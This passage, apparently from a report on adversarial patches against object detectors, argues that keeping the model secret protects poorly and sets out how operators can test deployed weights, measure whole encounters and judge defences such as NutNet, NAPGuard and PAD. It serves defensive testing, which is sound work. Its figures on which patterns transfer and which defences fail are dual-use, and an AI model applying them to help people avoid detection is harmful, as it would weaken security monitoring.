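But secrecy alone is a poor defence. The car whose stop-sign recognition failed in every run was a closed commercial product, and the patterns that defeated it were developed on public models. Many operators also have less to keep secret than they think, because few detectors are in very wide use and, in the tests by Wu and colleagues, retraining one from scratch usually gave no protection. A supplier or a tender document may also reveal the model without the operator noticing. Ensemble patterns further reduce the protection that secrecy gives.

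A successful hiding attack triggers no alarm, so an operator can't infer from a lack of recorded incidents that keeping the model secret is preventing attacks. If many sites run the same weights, a pattern that works at one will probably work at the others, so failures won't be independent across sites.

It makes sense to treat keeping the model secret as a way to lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and to plan the rest of the system as if attackers knew the model.

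### Consequences for testing

A test should use the deployed weights, with the operator's own thresholds, camera, tracker and alarm rule. Results for the public version of a model may not apply, as Wu and colleagues found when they tested the retrained YOLOv3. The patterns should include some transferred from other detectors, some made on ensembles and, for the worst case, one made for the deployed weights. Ordinary clothing and plain or random patterns of the same size serve as controls.

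The results should cover whole encounters as well as frames. Useful figures are the share of encounters without any alarm, the time until the first alarm, and the longest gap in seconds. The report should also include the result for the worst condition, because a mean over all conditions can hide a distance or angle at which the detector nearly always fails.

If a pattern fails in all three runs, as in most of the car tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, an operator needs about 59 independent encounters in which the pattern never works. A thousand frames from one walk past the camera count as one encounter.

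Figures for defences also need careful reading. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that NutNet was the best method at protecting detection, although NAPGuard was the best at locating patches. A third method, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

Results on familiar images can also be misleading. In tests by Cao and colleagues, NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell from 99 on INRIA photographs to between 43 and 58 on four sets of driving images. PAD, which blacks out suspected patches, lowered the attack's practical success rate on two of those sets and raised it on the other two. Huang and colleagues found that NAPGuard flagged the T-SEA pattern in 378 of 525 real photographs and AdvSerial in only one.

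An operator who adds such a filter, or uses adversarial training, should therefore measure how many people the complete system still misses, with and without the defence. The test should include patterns that weren't used to develop the defence. A second detector from another family that can raise an alarm by itself is a sensible addition because it doesn't depend on recognizing the pattern. The operator should test this addition separately with ensemble patterns, which are the most likely to fool both detectors.
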